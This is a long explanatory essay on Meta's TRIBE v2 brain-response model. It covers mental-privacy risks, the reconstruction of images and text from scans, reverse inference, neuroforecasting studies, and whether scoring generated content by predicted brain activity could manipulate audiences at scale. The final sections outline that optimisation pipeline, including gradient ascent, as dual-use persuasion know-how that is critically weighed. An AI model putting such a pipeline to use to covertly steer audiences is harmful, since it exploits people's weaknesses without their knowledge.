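The inequality describes an ideal analyst with unlimited skill and data. A real analyst may find patterns more easily once the data is in a better form, just as a doctor can read a temperature chart faster than a page of figures. Because TRIBE v2 learned from brain scans, it might bring out differences between clips that matter to viewers but that other software misses. Rodrigues's mixed results on how well people remember videos suggest that this sometimes happens, but those tests did not try to infer anything about particular viewers.

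A fair test would give two systems the same viewing histories and have them infer the same private fact, such as whether a user is depressed. Both would get ordinary descriptions of the clips, but only one would also get the predicted brain responses. If both did equally well, the loss of privacy would come from the viewing histories rather than from TRIBE v2.

Viewing histories are already powerful enough to cause concern. Pernet and colleagues compare the risk from shared brain scans with that from clicks, scroll paths and typing rhythms, which digital companies use every day to target individuals with advertising. They conclude that, faces aside, the scans should in theory be no riskier. They mean this to reassure people about scans, but it also suggests that the data social media companies collect is at least as risky.

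The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Privacy Is Power* (2020) that personal data give whoever holds them power to predict and influence what people do. Her argument helps explain why Ana might object to her profile even if it fell well short of mind-reading. If a platform decides that she is anxious and chooses her advertisements accordingly, the decision affects her whether or not it is correct. It could easily be wrong, since it would rest on the average responses of 25 healthy volunteers who may have little in common with her. But the same objection applies to a profile that uses no neuroscience, so it is a good argument for limiting what platforms record and infer but a weaker one for treating TRIBE v2 as a special threat to people who have never had a scan.

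### A model of one person

The answer is different for someone who provides up to an hour of scans to fine-tune the model, because the predictions are then based partly on measurements of that person's brain.

A volunteer in a scanner usually has some idea of what they will watch and can ask to stop. The owner of a personal model of that volunteer can use it for years afterwards to estimate how the volunteer's brain would respond to other clips, including campaign advertisements or sexual material that the volunteer would have refused to watch in a laboratory. Consent to one session would therefore be weak evidence that the volunteer would accept these later uses, unless it also covered what others could do with the model.

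How much the predictions would reveal is uncertain. Fine-tuning probably improves accuracy partly because the model learns where each area lies in that person's brain and how strongly it responds. d'Ascoli and colleagues found differences of this kind between four people when they mapped which areas were best predicted by sight, sound or language. These differences are specific to each person but not very intimate.

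Attitudes are harder to capture. A personal model could learn how someone feels about a politician only if that feeling affected the scans it was trained on. A feature film is unlikely to evoke the feeling, but an hour of political speeches might, and anyone who wanted to build a revealing model would choose such material. The accuracy scores in the TRIBE v2 paper don't separate the effects of anatomy from those of opinion, so they can't show how well this would work.

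A personal model is also a file that its owner can copy or lose. In Meta's tests, each volunteer's part of the model consisted of about 2.6 million numbers. The theft of such a file would be harder to remedy than the theft of a password, because people would find it hard to change how their visual cortex responds to faces.

### Decoding with an encoding model

An encoding model can help decode a brain recording by showing which of several candidate stimuli fits it best, for example which of ten known films the person was watching. If r is the recording and f(s) is the predicted response to a candidate s, the decoder looks for the candidate with the smallest ‖r − f(s)‖², the squared difference summed over every location and moment. It can also favour candidates that are plausible to begin with, such as grammatical sentences over random words.

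A decoder's accuracy depends heavily on how many candidates it has to choose from. Suppose that the prediction for the right clip has a correlation of 0.2 with the recording, about what the first TRIBE achieved for individuals, and that predictions for wrong clips have a correlation of zero on average. With 100 independent measurements from one place in the brain, the decoder would choose correctly between two clips about 92% of the time. With a thousand clips, it would be right about one time in eight. Real decoders do better because they combine many places in the brain, but they are also better at picking an item from a short list than at identifying one that isn't among the candidates.

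Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin found a way to decode speech without a fixed list. In their 2023 study, a language model proposed several ways to continue a sentence. An encoding model, trained on the participant's own scans, predicted the brain response to each proposal. The decoder kept the versions that fitted the recording best, then asked the language model to extend those. (The podcast recordings in TRIBE v2's training data come from the same laboratory.)

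Participants first spent 16 hours in the scanner, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper. The decoder got 92% to 94% of words wrong, but Matuschak points out that this measure is misleading because the decoder was built to recover the gist. For example, when a narrator mentioned not having a driving licence yet, it produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive. It also worked to some extent when people silently imagined telling a story or watched films without sound. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*, a later paper by some of TRIBE v2's creators, explains that the decoder could not recover exact words because fMRI is too slow to separate them.

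Tang and colleagues also tested whether the decoder worked on people who did not cooperate. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance, so it needed hours of training on each person's own scans. Participants could also disrupt the decoding by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story while the recording played. The researchers warned that later systems might overcome these obstacles, and that someone could misuse even inaccurate output.

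### How much cooperation decoders still need

The training time has fallen sharply since then, at least for pictures. In *MindEye2*, Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) trained a system on seven people who had spent many hours in the scanner, then adapted it to a new person with one hour of scans. Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025) got much better results from the same amount of scanning in *Brain-IT*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

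Brain-IT uses data from people who looked at thousands of everyday photographs in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, and reports averages for four of them. The system sorts about 40,000 small volumes of each brain, mostly in visual areas, into 128 groups that behave alike in different people. One part of the system estimates what the picture shows, and another its rough layout and colours. An image generator starts from the layout and fills in the rest. Because everyone shares these groups, adapting the system to a new person requires learning only what each small volume of that person's brain does.

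One of the tests asks whether software can tell from the reconstruction which of two pictures the person saw, so guessing would score 50%.

| System | Scans of the person | Correct choices | Pixel correlation with the real picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 93.0% | 0.322 |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 79.2% | 0.195 |
| Brain-IT | 40 hours | 96.4% | 0.386 |
| Brain-IT | 1 hour | 93.0% | 0.331 |

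Beliy and colleagues say that even 15 minutes of scans gave meaningful reconstructions, but they acknowledge that the system sometimes gets the subject or details of a picture wrong. Image generators can produce a convincing photograph from very little guidance, so a sharp picture is not necessarily accurate. The "new" people came from the same study as the others, with the same scanner and the same kind of photographs, which made the transfer easier than it would be with a stranger in another hospital.

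Brain-IT also uses an encoding model, but to create training data rather than to choose between candidates. The team used the model to predict brain responses to about 120,000 photographs that nobody had viewed in the scanner, then added these pairs to the training data. Benchetrit and colleagues used TRIBE v2's artificial scans in the same way, which improved their decoders' ability to find the right picture by up to 68% when real scans were scarce. For people in the dataset that Brain-IT used, about seven hours of real scans supplemented with artificial ones worked as well as ten hours of real scans alone. Adding too many artificial scans made the results worse.

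TRIBE v2 can cut the time someone must spend in a scanner before another system can reconstruct what they see, which is the most direct way it could weaken mental privacy. Other groups are trying to shorten the time that remains. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) is about reconstructing pictures for people on whom the system never trained, and *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) is about doing it while the person is still in the scanner. If both approaches mature, people would lose the protection that long training gave in 2023. They would still have to lie in the scanner to be recorded, and could ruin the recording by moving their head.

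### Typing under a scanner

Meta's best-known decoder, Brain2Qwerty v2, learns to convert brain recordings directly into text, without an encoding model. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people with MEG for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that volunteers heard a sentence, waited briefly and typed it without seeing the text. The useful signals came mainly from the motor cortex, which controls the fingers.

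The system converts the signals into characters, groups these into words, and passes the result to a language model that turns it into a sentence. It got 39% of words wrong on average, and 22% for the best participant. The Decoder reports that 47% of that person's sentences had at most one wrong word, while Meta AI gave the figure as "more than half" in its announcement. Surgical implants get fewer than 2% of words wrong when they decode typing.

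There is good evidence that the first Brain2Qwerty used brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested whether it was exploiting the rhythm of the keystrokes by replacing the brain signals with artificial ones that kept the same timing structure. Character accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, not far above the 3.45% expected by chance.

However, some of the fluency in the second version comes from the language model. According to The Decoder, adding it reduced the share of wrong words from 55% to 39% but raised the share of wrong characters from 28% to 31%. When the signal is weak, the model still produces a grammatical sentence. One volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road" and the system returned "had she not fallen down the stairs". If an employer or the police used such a system, it could attribute to someone a clear statement they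 never thought, and nothing in the wording would show that it was invented.

Training on other people's recordings also made each volunteer easier to decode. *Text Without Typing*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the median error was 66.5% of words when the system trained on one person alone and 47.8% when it also trained on the others. One person's decision to share brain recordings can therefore make other people, who have no say in it, slightly easier to decode. Each of the nine volunteers had still provided hours of their own recordings.

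Brain2Qwerty v2 recovers sentences that people are physically typing, and has not been shown to pick up thoughts they keep to themselves. Meta AI says the system can decode in real time, but The Decoder and The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) report that it cannot yet do this. The Next Web adds that the patients the system is meant to help may be unable to type, so serving them would probably mean retraining it on imagined movements.

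### Whether a headset could replace the scanner

All these systems use equipment that a person would almost certainly notice. A device worn at home would remove that protection, and the obvious candidate is EEG, which reads electrical activity from the scalp. Meta's researchers compared it with MEG in the first Brain2Qwerty study, which recorded 35 people. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) reports that 32% of characters were wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. According to The Decoder, these rates fell to 29% and 65% in the published version. Even in a laboratory, EEG was of little use for reading what someone typed, because nearly two in three characters were wrong.

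Decoding silent thought is harder still, partly because researchers need examples in which they know what the person was thinking. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) recommends using easier tasks in place of a large collection of labelled inner speech. When people read silently, the text on the screen is the label. The method still requires people to read what the researchers ask them to.

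MEG may become more portable. The Decoder reports that Meta's team sees promise in sensors that work at room temperature, and that Brain2Qwerty v2 performed almost as well with half its sensors. Room-temperature sensors would still need magnetic shielding. The light-based method, fNIRS, measures blood oxygen, as fMRI does, so it is the closest match to TRIBE v2's output. But it reaches only the outer part of the brain, and Pernet and colleagues note that small changes in sensor placement make results difficult to reproduce between sessions.

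TRIBE v2 learned from fMRI alone, so developers could not simply connect a headset to it. They would first have to link the two kinds of signal, probably by recording many people with both. Even so, a headset would raise a privacy problem that the research datasets mostly avoid, because its maker would know from the wearer's login whose brain it was recording. Pernet and colleagues rate a basic summary of an EEG or MEG recording, its strength at each frequency, at 4 out of 5 for singling people out. The maker might therefore be able to use the signal to recognise someone who opened a second account under a false name.

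## Whether predicted brain activity tells what people feel or will do

TRIBE v2 predicts changes in blood oxygen, but advertisers want to know whether viewers will be moved and whether they will buy. Marketing writers have tended not to explain how to infer one from the other. For example, the model has no output for attention, so someone has to decide which parts of the predicted brain map indicate that a viewer is paying attention. The trade publication The Keyword skipped this step when it imagined a brand comparing two video advertisements. It suggested that TRIBE v2 might show attention peaking early in a fast, energetic advertisement and lasting longer in a calm one narrated by a person.

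### Inferring a feeling from a brain region

Reverse inference means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person has a certain feeling or thought. The usual example is inferring fear from activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain. The amygdala tends to become more active when people see frightened faces or expect an electric shock, but it also responds to happy faces, appetising food, erotic pictures and new things, so its activity is not a sure sign of fear. People can also feel fear without the amygdala. In 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked three people with severe damage to both amygdalas to inhale air rich in carbon dioxide, and all three had panic attacks.

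The psychologist Russell Poldrack set out the general problem in 2006. A typical experiment frightens people and finds that a region responds, which gives the probability of activity (A) when there is fear (F). Reverse inference needs the probability of fear when there is activity. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(F | A) = P(A | F) P(F) / [P(A | F) P(F) + P(A | not F) P(not F)]

Suppose the amygdala responds to 80% of frightening clips and 40% of other clips, and that one clip in ten is frightening. If the amygdala responds to a clip, the probability that the clip is frightening is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%. The response is evidence of fear because it raises the probability from 10%, but the clip is still probably not frightening.

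Poldrack did a similar calculation with real data for Broca's area and language, one of the best-known pairings in neuroscience. In a database of published experiments, Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language and 199 of 2,353 that did not. If the initial probability that language is involved is 50%, activity in Broca's area raises it to only 69%.

In 2011, the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom wrote in The New York Times that people literally love their iPhones. He based this on scans of 16 people, which showed that the phones activated the insula, a fold of cortex he associated with love and compassion. Poldrack and more than forty colleagues disputed this claim, replying that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies.

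Other researchers thought Poldrack's argument too pessimistic. Florian Hutzler pointed out in 2014 that the calculation for Broca's area leaves out what the volunteers were doing. If researchers know the task, they can consider only how the region behaves during similar tasks, which can make the inference much stronger. The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in the same year that scientists usually compare two explanations, so a region's activity can be evidence for one of them even if the region responds to other things too. In the amygdala example, activity is twice as likely with a frightening clip as with any other, so it favours fear by two to one, however rare frightening clips are.

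These replies work well for laboratory scans, which provide new information about the volunteer, but they help less with TRIBE v2. Someone who knows that a clip comes from a horror film already has good reason to expect fear, and the predicted activity is not independent evidence because the model computed it from the same clip.

Researchers can also use a pattern across the whole brain instead of a single region. In 2015, Luke Chang and colleagues trained software to find the pattern that accompanied unpleasant feelings while people looked at disturbing photographs. In new people, the software could distinguish the pictures they had rated most unpleasant from the mildest ones more than 90% of the time. Using activity in the amygdala alone was much less accurate. Someone could look for such a pattern in TRIBE v2's predictions, but they would first have to show that it still worked without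 the deep brain regions missing from the public model.

### Forecasting a crowd from a few brains

An advertiser would not need such interpretations if activity in some brain region reliably coincided with higher sales. This is the idea behind neuroforecasting, in which researchers scan the brains of a small group and use the results to forecast what a much larger public will do.

In an influential early test, *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (2012), Emily Falk, Berkman and Lieberman studied advertisements against smoking. According to the University of Oregon's *A few individual brains may predict the behaviors of larger populations*, they scanned 31 heavy smokers who wanted to quit and showed them three television campaigns that had not yet aired. All the advertisements promoted the same telephone helpline, so the researchers could compare calls before and after each campaign.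 Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, correctly predicted how the campaigns would rank, while the smokers' own judgements did not. However, three campaigns can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess would have had a one in six chance of being right.

Falk's team later tested more messages, scanning 50 smokers as they looked at 40 anti-smoking images and comparing the results with those of a campaign that reached 800,000 smokers in New York State, Technology Networks reported. Images that produced more activity in the same part of the brain tended to get a better response from the public.

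In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned the brains of 30 people as they decided whether to contribute to 36 documentary projects raising funds on the website Kickstarter. Each person had been given $5, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision, so any contribution could cost real money. The 18 projects that went on to reach their funding targets had produced more activity than the others in the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that responds to the prospect of a reward. The volunteers' ratings and decisions did not forecast which projects would succeed. A second experiment, with 32 people and 36 projects, had a similar result.

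The forecasts were only slightly better than guessing. In the second experiment 22 projects failed, so predicting failure every time would have been right in 61.1% of cases, the same as the brain data. (The comparison would be unfair if the researchers first balanced successes and failures, as they did when predicting individual choices.) In the first experiment, the type of picture on the project's page, which is visible without a scanner, was a better guide than the brain data. Projects showing faces succeeded 83% of the time, those showing text 50% and those showing places 17%. A rule that predicted success for faces, predicted failure for places and guessed at random for the rest would have been right about 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the main brain model and 67% for one that used the whole brain. However, that rule was devised with the results already known, and the accumbens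 result remained after Genevsky and his co-authors controlled for the type of picture.

*Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market* (Tong, Acikalin and colleagues, 2020) came closest to the situation of someone scrolling through a feed. Volunteers (36, according to Stanford News, 2020) watched 32 YouTube videos in a scanner and could stop each one after the first four to eight seconds. The researchers compared the volunteers' brain activity with each video's views per day on YouTube and how much of it YouTube viewers had watched on average.

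Activity in the nucleus accumbens during the first four seconds had a correlation of 0.46 with the number of views (on a logarithmic scale). Average activity over the whole video did not improve the forecasts in the same way. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 32 videos. By a standard calculation, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.70.

Sharing news is a more deliberate choice. In *A neural model of valuation and information virality*, Scholz, Baek and colleagues (2017) scanned 41 people, then another 39, while they read the headlines and summaries of 80 New York Times health articles. Readers had shared these articles a total of 117,611 times within 30 days of publication. Articles with more shares produced more activity in two areas that help assign value, one around the nucleus accumbens and one in the medial prefrontal cortex. In *Health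 news sharing is reflected in distributed reward-related brain activity*, Doré, Scholz and colleagues (2020) found that a reward-related pattern across the whole brain was also associated with sharing, beyond what those two areas and people's own reports could explain.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, returned to the crowdfunding and video experiments and recruited new people online to make similar choices. There were 2,956 participants for the projects and 992 for the videos. The original volunteers' accumbens activity forecast these choices even among the quarter of online participants least like them in age, sex and other characteristics. The volunteers' own choices forecast the crowdfunding results only among the quarter most like them, and did not forecast the video results.

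The researchers' explanation is that an early emotional reaction is more widely shared than the decision that follows, which also depends on each person's memories and circumstances. Consistent with this, volunteers' responses to the same item were more alike in the nucleus accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex. Brain data from 20 to 25 people seemed to be enough for a forecast, but the researchers reused the old scans, so this was not a full replication. The online participants' preferences also correlated only weakly with actual results on Kickstarter (0.12) and YouTube (0.24), and neither correlation was statistically significant, so forecasting what these participants would choose does little to forecast the real market.

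The table shows how well each kind of data predicted outcomes, alone and in combination. The crowdfunding figures from 2017 are percentages of correct forecasts, and the others are percentages of variance explained.

| Study | Outcome | Ratings or choices | Brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2017 | Kickstarter success, first experiment | 52.9 | 59.1 | 56.5 |
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2017 | Kickstarter success, second experiment | 55.8 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
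| Scholz and colleagues | News sharing, first group | 11.3 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Scholz and colleagues | News sharing, second group | 13.8 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Tong and colleagues | YouTube views per day | Not significant | 28 | 23 |
| Tong and colleagues | Share of each video watched | 35 | 16 | 51 |
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2025 | Online funding choices | 9.9 | 25.2 | 31.1 |
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2025 | Online viewing choices | 0.5 | 21.6 | 22.7 |

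Adding brain data to people's stated intentions explained another 5 to 8 percentage points of the variance in news sharing. For the share of each video watched, brain data explained another 16 points, although the volunteers' own viewing was the better single predictor. In the 2017 crowdfunding experiments, adding ratings and choices to the brain data made the forecasts slightly worse. Measured brain activity seems to contain information about the public's behaviour that small groups don't reveal in other ways, but how much it helps is uncertain because each experiment tested only 32 to 80 items.

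Brain activity was much less useful for predicting what the scanned people themselves would do. In the first crowdfunding experiment, volunteers' ratings of the projects predicted their own decisions with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for activity in selected brain regions. Combining the two did not improve on the ratings alone, giving 85.7% accuracy.

The wider literature is encouraging but comes largely from a few connected groups. *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, a recent analysis of raw data from 16 studies with 572 participants and 739 messages, found that activity linked to reward and social thinking was associated with how well messages worked, both for the people scanned and for the public. Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* lists Falk, Scholz, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, who ran many of the original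 experiments, among the analysis's authors. Pooling the data made the estimates more precise, but a test by an independent team would be better evidence that the effect is general.

Some results have been harder to repeat. In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (Stallen, Borg and Knutson, 2021), accumbens activity in 34 people forecast whether share prices would rise or fall, and anterior insula activity forecast when they would change direction. The researchers then registered their plan for a second experiment with 39 people before running it. In their summary, they report that insula activity again forecast changes of direction, but they do not report that accumbens activity again forecast rises and falls.

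### When the brain activity is itself a prediction

All these experiments used real scans. Replacing the scans with TRIBE v2's predictions adds another source of error, because the predictions may be wrong. If predicted activity is related to behaviour only through measured activity, its correlation with behaviour is the correlation between predicted and measured activity multiplied by the correlation between measured activity and behaviour.

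TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with measured brain activity at best, and Tong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between measured activity and views. Multiplying the two gives about 0.18, which means predicted activity would explain 3% of the variation in views, compared with 21% for measured activity. Even this estimate is generous, because the 0.46 came from the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region, and d'Ascoli and colleagues reported lower accuracy for deep regions. With that lower accuracy, the product would be below 0.1.

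This is a rough guide, since the 0.4 measures how well the model follows a signal over time, while the 0.46 comes from comparing whole videos. Predicted activity could also forecast behaviour better than the product of the two figures suggests, if it captured something about a clip that affects behaviour but is lost in the noise of real scans. Only a direct comparison of the predictions with behaviour would show whether it does.

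Sahu and Pandey tested whether TRIBE v2 could identify the most replayed parts of the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, which ranged from music and comedy to science lessons. YouTube shows which parts of a video people replay most. To measure the overall strength of the predicted brain response in each second, they squared the response at every point on the cortex, averaged the squares and took the square root. Because people often replay the opening of a video, they removed broad trends over time from both the response strengths and the replay figures before comparing them.

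The remaining correlation was 0.058, not significantly different from zero. Simple loudness did about as well, at 0.040. The researchers also tried separate brain networks and the part of the medial prefrontal cortex that matters in studies of persuasion, but the results were no better. Stronger predicted responses also weren't associated with more views or likes for the video as a whole. Ethan's practice of rewriting passages with low predicted activity relies on much the same link between strong responses and interest, so these results are evidence against it.

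In one attempt, the researchers trained software to predict replays from the whole map of predicted brain activity. Its forecasts for videos it had not seen had a correlation of 0.47 with actual replays. The researchers got the same 0.47 without the brain predictions, using only the average replay curve of the other videos. The software had learned the typical course of replays over the first minute. When the researchers removed that course more thoroughly, the forecasts matched a video's own replays (0.14) no better than those of unrelated videos (0.15). A company selling "neural" predictions of engagement could easily report the 0.47 correlation in good faith.

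The test does not rule out a small effect. Sahu and Pandey estimate that the data exclude correlations above roughly 0.14 and that the results are about three times more likely if there is no effect than under a standard alternative hypothesis. All the videos were already popular, with at least 80,000 views, so comparing whole videos provides little evidence about what separates a success from a flop. People may also replay a passage because they missed a word rather than because they couldn't look away.

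Sahu and Pandey blame the result partly on averaging, which they think removes the individual variation that a behavioural forecast needs. The 2025 findings of Genevsky and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. If accumbens activity forecasts the public's choices because it is similar across people, averaging over many people should preserve the useful part. The public model does not cover the accumbens, which seems at least as good an explanation. A version that covered it would be a better test, provided it predicted activity there accurately.

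Memory is the other behaviour that has been tested directly. Rodrigues found mixed results on two collections of short videos. In one, the video features from which TRIBE v2 computes its predicted brain responses were better than the responses themselves at predicting how well people remembered the clips. Adding the responses to those features raised the rank correlation with memory only slightly, from 0.594 to 0.609. Software built specifically to predict how memorable a video is reaches about 0.67 to 0.74.

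No published study appears to have tested whether TRIBE v2's predictions forecast purchases or votes. Existing tests cover replays, views, likes and memory. Even a good forecast of memory would not show that the model can forecast purchases, because people remember many advertisements for things they never buy.

### What a prediction can add to behavioural data

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little benefit for a large platform. Because the clip is TRIBE v2's only input, its prediction for a political advertisement is the same wherever and whenever the advertisement is shown. By the data-processing inequality, the prediction cannot contain more information about the audience's behaviour than the clip itself does.

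A forecaster could still use what the model learned from brain scans to pick out the relevant features of a clip without learning them from thousands of examples. This should help less as the forecaster collects more behavioural data, because the forecaster could learn the same features directly from enough examples.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that advertisements differ in their true click rates with variance τ², that a single showing has variance σ², and that a prediction has a correlation of r with the true click rate. The prediction reduces uncertainty about an advertisement as much as n real showings would, where

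n = (σ² / τ²) × r² / (1 − r²).

If advertisements have an average click rate of 1% and a standard deviation between them of 0.2 percentage points, σ² / τ² is about 2,475. A prediction with a correlation of 0.14, the upper limit in the replay study, would then be as informative as showing the advertisement about 50 times. A correlation of 0.46, as found for measured accumbens activity in the YouTube experiment, would be equivalent to about 660 showings. These figures give only a rough scale, because the click rates are invented and the correlations come from other tasks. A platform with billions of users can show an advertisement 660 times almost immediately and learn how its actual audience reacts.

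The strongest argument for using predicted brain activity is that someone may need a forecast before there is any audience. A new advertisement has no clicks, and a campaign may want to choose between fifty drafts without showing any in public. A small company may never get enough responses to learn which of two drafts works better. In such cases, a prediction as informative as even a few hundred showings could be useful, and it would cost far less than recruiting volunteers and renting a brain scanner.

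A large platform has records of how people responded to enormous numbers of earlier clips, and it can use them to train software that forecasts reactions to a new clip from its pictures, sound and words. TRIBE v2 would have to improve on those forecasts. According to The Keyword, Meta's advertising systems already use what people have clicked, watched or ignored to predict how ads will perform.

The reply is stronger for content unlike anything in those records, since software trained on one kind of video may do badly on another. Rodrigues tested this by training on one collection of videos and forecasting how well people would remember videos in the other. In one direction, forecasts from predicted brain responses had a rank correlation of 0.377 with the true scores, compared with 0.301 for forecasts from the video features, or 0.325 after Rodrigues tuned the method for the new collection.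 In the other direction, the correlations were 0.139 for the brain responses and 0.450 for the video features. Predicted brain activity can therefore help with unfamiliar material, but it can also make a forecast much worse.

Predicted brain activity is hard to use for predicting outcomes that a platform rarely observes, such as how someone votes. Clicks are a poor substitute for votes, and a campaign gets a result only once every few years, so there is little data for learning which predicted brain activity goes with a changed vote. A campaign that instead chose a brain region because of its reputed link to fear or desire would again be relying on reverse inference.

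## Whether such predictions could be used to manipulate people at scale

Predicted brain responses could help a campaign win votes without manipulating anyone, since honest persuasion also wins votes. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. A good argument does that too, so manipulation must differ from honest persuasion in how it influences people.

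### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and with coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. These contrasts do not define manipulation, because some influences that are neither, such as dressing well for a job interview, seem innocent.

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups. They treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each definition fits some ordinary cases poorly. Nagging, for example, seems manipulative but involves no trickery. A graphic picture of smoking's effects on the lungs works largely on the feelings, yet it is not obviously manipulative.

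Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, wrote their definition with digital media in mind. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly steering someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by thinking about what was affecting the decision. By this test, a nutrition label does not manipulate shoppers, but a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level plausibly does. (They add that this might still be justified.)

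Open guilt trips and peer pressure fit this definition poorly, because the target usually knows what is going on. Susser and his co-authors reply that these are mostly failed attempts to influence someone covertly. Noggle himself argued in 2025 that manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, a misplaced emotion or akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. A parent who gives in to nagging for a new phone while still thinking it a bad idea has made this last kind of mistake. Other philosophers may not accept that pressure always works this way.

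To judge a tool like TRIBE v2, it is enough to define manipulation as influence that relies on being hidden or on exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons. Joel Rudinow proposed a similar definition in 1978. Merely engaging content holds people's attention because they find it funny, beautiful or interesting, and they can usually say that this is why.

### A trailer, a feed and a political advertisement

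Suppose a studio uses TRIBE v2 to choose the most exciting cut of an action film's trailer. Viewers don't know about the software, but they know that a trailer is an advertisement showing the best moments, and they can tell what is attracting them. Excitement is also a reason to see an action film, so this is ordinary showmanship. It would become manipulation if the studio made a slow family drama look like a thriller, because viewers would then buy tickets on a false belief. That would be true whether the studio chose the misleading cut with a brain model or with a test audience.

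On Michael Klenk's stricter account, people manipulate when they influence others without caring whether their method reveals any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A studio that automatically released the highest-scoring cut, without checking whether it represented the film, would fit that description. Automated editing in general could therefore be manipulative on this account even if nobody intends to exploit anyone.

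A teenager who meant to sleep at eleven might still be scrolling at one through a feed tuned to keep her watching when she is tired. She knows the app is designed to keep her there, so the influence is not entirely hidden, although she may not realise that the feed changes when she is tired. The stronger reason to call it manipulation is that it uses her fatigue to keep her watching against her own judgement. On another night she might stay up just as long to finish a series she loves and be glad she did. Both nights could look the same in a record of minutes watched, so a system that maximises viewing time can shift from engaging people to exploiting them.

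TRIBE v2 could only help choose the clips. It could not detect her tiredness, since its only input is the clip. A platform would have to infer her state from her behaviour. According to Susser and colleagues, Facebook reportedly claimed in 2017 that it could do this with teenagers who felt insecure, though the company said it had never used this to target advertisements.

A political advertisement tuned to suppress deliberation is the clearest of these cases. Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo, whose views Noggle discusses, both regard deliberately making someone reason worse as manipulation. By their standard, the advertisement would be manipulative even if everything in it were true. An advertisement that frightens people about a real flood risk is different, because the fear may help them take the risk as seriously as they should.

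The campaign might fail, however. Its organizers would need to know what suppressed deliberation looks like on a predicted brain map, and low activity in frontal regions could equally mean that the message was easy to follow. Trying to manipulate people can be wrong even if it fails, but the danger to the public depends on whether the manipulation works.

### The argument for large-scale manipulation

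The worry about TRIBE v2 rests on four premises:

1. A model can score any piece of content by the brain response it predicts.
2. A generator can make many variants, so that someone can keep the one with the best score.
3. The score tracks how strongly the content influences people.
4. The audience cannot notice the influence.

If all four are true, anyone with a brain model and a generator could cheaply influence a very large audience without their being able to detect it. Whether this would also exploit a weakness depends on what raises the score.

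TRIBE v2 outputs a map of predicted brain activity, and someone has to decide how to turn that map into a single score. They could add up the activity everywhere, use a region thought to be linked to the response they want, or train software to find the pattern that goes with clicks or purchases. Training is the most defensible method, but it requires the kind of behavioural data that the brain model was supposed to replace. Computing time is not much of an obstacle. Sahu and Pandey needed 6 to 13 minutes on a graphics processor for each clip, of which they analysed the first minute. At that rate, scoring 100 variants would take 10 to 22 hours on one machine, or 6 to 13 minutes on 100 machines.

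Generative AI can already write a hundred versions of a slogan or re-edit a video a hundred ways. Choosing among these versions by predicted brain response helps only if they differ in ways that matter to the audience, however good the predictions are. Someone could get that variety by asking for very different approaches, such as a joke, a testimonial and a warning.

A program can also repeatedly adjust the input in whichever direction raises the predicted response, rather than working from finished variants. This technique is called gradient ascent. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies it to Meta's model to find which inputs produce the strongest predicted response in each brain region. The paper also warns that how such methods behave on whole-brain models is largely unstudied.

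### Experiments that steered real brains

Researchers have used a model's predictions to change real brain activity. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a neural network to design images meant to drive chosen neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Recordings from the animals showed that the method gave the researchers some control over those neurons. Many of the images looked like abstract textures.

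In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues scanned five volunteers reading 1,000 six-word sentences. They trained an encoding model to predict the average response of the language network, a set of regions on the left side of the brain that respond to language. They then ran about 1.8 million sentences through the model and kept the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest.

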